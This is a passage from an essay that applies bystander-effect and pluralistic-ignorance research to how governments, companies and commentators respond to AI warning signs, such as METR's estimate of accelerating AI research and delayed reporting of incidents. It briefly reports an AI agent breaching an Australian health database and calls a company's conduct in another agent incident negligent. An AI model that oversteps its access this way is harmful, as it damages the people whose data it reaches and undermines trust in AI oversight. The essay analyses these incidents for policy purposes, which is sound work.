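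It is also a strong response to a breach that did little damage, which suggests that clarity mattered more than severity. Lindegaard and colleagues found something similar in street fights, where bystanders reacted to aggression but the researchers detected no effect of how severe it was.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this, the most important being that Australia was the victim. In the experiments, the victim always wants help, and researchers measure whether other people provide it. A fairer test would be whether governments that no agent had attacked reacted as firmly, which the Australian documents don't show.

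The breach may also be only part of the reason for the Australian government's response. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that the government was taking a tougher line on AI even before the breach. Some of the recommendations are tentative too. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory and time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. The government did not release the review's findings.

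The delay before the email is a problem for the pessimistic reading. As far as the tabled documents show, OpenAI was the only organisation that knew about the breach until 10 September. A sole witness is supposed to be the quickest to act, yet OpenAI took at least 29 days from documenting the breach to reporting it. The presence of other organisations can't have caused that delay, because there were none. OpenAI had reasons for hesitating that no passer-by has, since it owned the agent and stood to be blamed. (Diffusion of responsibility among its own employees is possible, but the documents don't show who there knew what.)

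### What people can see of one another's reactions

Pluralistic ignorance depends on people appearing calm to one another, but many people in public arguments about AI do not look calm. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the METR estimate on the day it came out. ABC News reported a poll in October in which most Americans called AI bad for society. Their answers may reflect worries about jobs or data centres more than loss of control, so the poll is only weak evidence of concern about dangerous AI. But a worried person who reads about it learns that worry is common, which the students in the waiting room could not learn from one another.

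The presence of other people seems to do little to reduce helping when they react honestly, as strangers do when they flinch at a noise. Public reactions to a warning sign about AI are probably less honest than a flinch, because companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to look calm and some commentators have reasons to sound alarmed.

With the redactions, most commentators on METR's estimate are in the position of Ross and Braband's blind confederate, whose calm meant nothing because he could not have known about the smoke. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at publicly released models can still make a case that the pace has hardly changed, but that the acceleration shows up when Anthropic's internal models are added. An outsider's calm is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The informative reactions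 come from people who saw the evidence, and METR's staff reported that progress had sped up.

Grace suggests that a fire alarm may help simply because it is objective. Someone who would feel silly checking for a fire because of a smell can point to the alarm. An official who was already uneasy could point to METR's report in the same way, which would work better if readers could check the evidence behind it.

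### Where the comparison breaks down

No one can observe a bystander effect in any of the three cases, because that would require a comparison with people who faced the same event alone. For example, we can't see how Australia would have reacted to the breach if no other government had known about it. Slow or weak reactions could reflect a bystander effect, but they could also reflect caution, self-interest, poor procedures or a correct belief that the matter is minor.

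#### Minutes and months

Participants in the experiments had a few minutes to act, usually on a single decision. Officials and employees have months, and many chances to change their minds. As an invented example, suppose that an employee who alone knows about a problem has a 10 percent chance of raising it in any given week, and that this falls to 5 percent if the employee knows that colleagues are also aware of it. After twelve weeks, the chance that the employee has spoken up is 72 percent if no one else knows and 46 percent if colleagues do. After a year, it is over 99 percent and 93 percent.

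Under these assumptions, the presence of others mostly delays action, which is close to Grace's account of concern building slowly. The seizure experiment shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale, since students who believed four others were listening caught up somewhat after the microphone cut out. But the calculation treats each week as a separate decision. Somebody who has explained away a warning once may find it easier to do so again, and then the gap between people alone and people in groups would not close. How much harm the delay does depends on how fast the danger grows, which METR was trying to estimate.

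#### People whose job it is to respond

The experimenters chose participants with no special duty to help, but people with such a duty do much of the work on AI warning signs. For example, Services Australia has a cybersecurity team that checks an inbox every day, and METR exists to evaluate models. Baumeister's 1988 experiment with group leaders suggests that an assigned duty weakens the bystander effect.

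The nine days it took for the prime minister's office to hear about OpenAI's email seem to have been due more to procedure than to bystander inhibition. The cybersecurity team found the message on a Friday afternoon, began checking it on Monday, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. A passer-by who sees that a man has fallen off a ladder can help without this kind of checking.

A legal duty to report within a fixed time would go further, because it specifies who must act and by when, which removes the excuse that someone else might. It would help less with ambiguity. A company that sincerely considers an agent's behaviour benign may conclude that it has nothing to report, unless the rule depends on what the agent did rather than how the company interprets it.

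Even when a company sets a warning threshold in advance, it can be unclear whether its models have crossed it. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

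#### Emergencies that one helper cannot solve

In most of the experiments, one helper was enough. This is also true of some AI incidents. For example, it took only one email to inform Australia about its portal. Slowing AI development is different, because a company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors.

In the rational-choice account, people ask whether their own action would make a difference. Suppose each of five companies thinks each of the others has an independent 60 percent chance of acting.

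| | One company is enough | All five have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The others each act with probability 60% | 0.4⁴, or about 3% | 0.6⁴, or about 13% |
| The others each act with probability 90% | 0.1⁴, or 0.01% | 0.9⁴, or about 66% |

The figures are the chance that one company's action decides the outcome. If one company's action is enough, a company that expects the others to act has a reason to do nothing, as in the ordinary bystander effect. If all five have to act, confidence in the others is the main reason to act, because a company that trusts its rivals to join in has a 66 percent chance of deciding the outcome, while one that doubts them has little chance.

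Greitemeyer and Mügge's finding that the presence of others did not reduce helping when a task took more than one person may therefore not apply to rival firms. It probably applies only where people expect the others to do their part. The physical-support account has the same limit. An ally's strength is useless against software, but an ally who commits to acting is valuable, and competitors are less likely to make that commitment than friends walking to a car park.

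#### Honest disagreement

In a staged emergency, the experimenter decides in advance that the event should look like an emergency, and so can count doing nothing as a failure to help. With AI, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so doing little isn't necessarily a failure of that kind. Some people who do little about the warning signs have looked at them and think the danger is small or of a different kind, rather than waiting to see whether others look worried. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls OpenAI's behaviour in the Hugging Face incident negligent, yet expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the companies' current course.

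Forecasts also differ among people who take the larger danger seriously, follow the subject closely and argue in public. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised that the acceleration surprised so many others.

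Researchers could tell honest disagreement from pluralistic ignorance with a fairly simple survey, by asking officials or AI company employees how worried they are about a particular warning sign and how worried they think their colleagues are. If most are privately worried but believe their colleagues are not, they are in the same position as the students in the smoke-filled room. If they guess one another's views accurately and still disagree, the disagreement is real, and learning what others think would not by itself move them to act.
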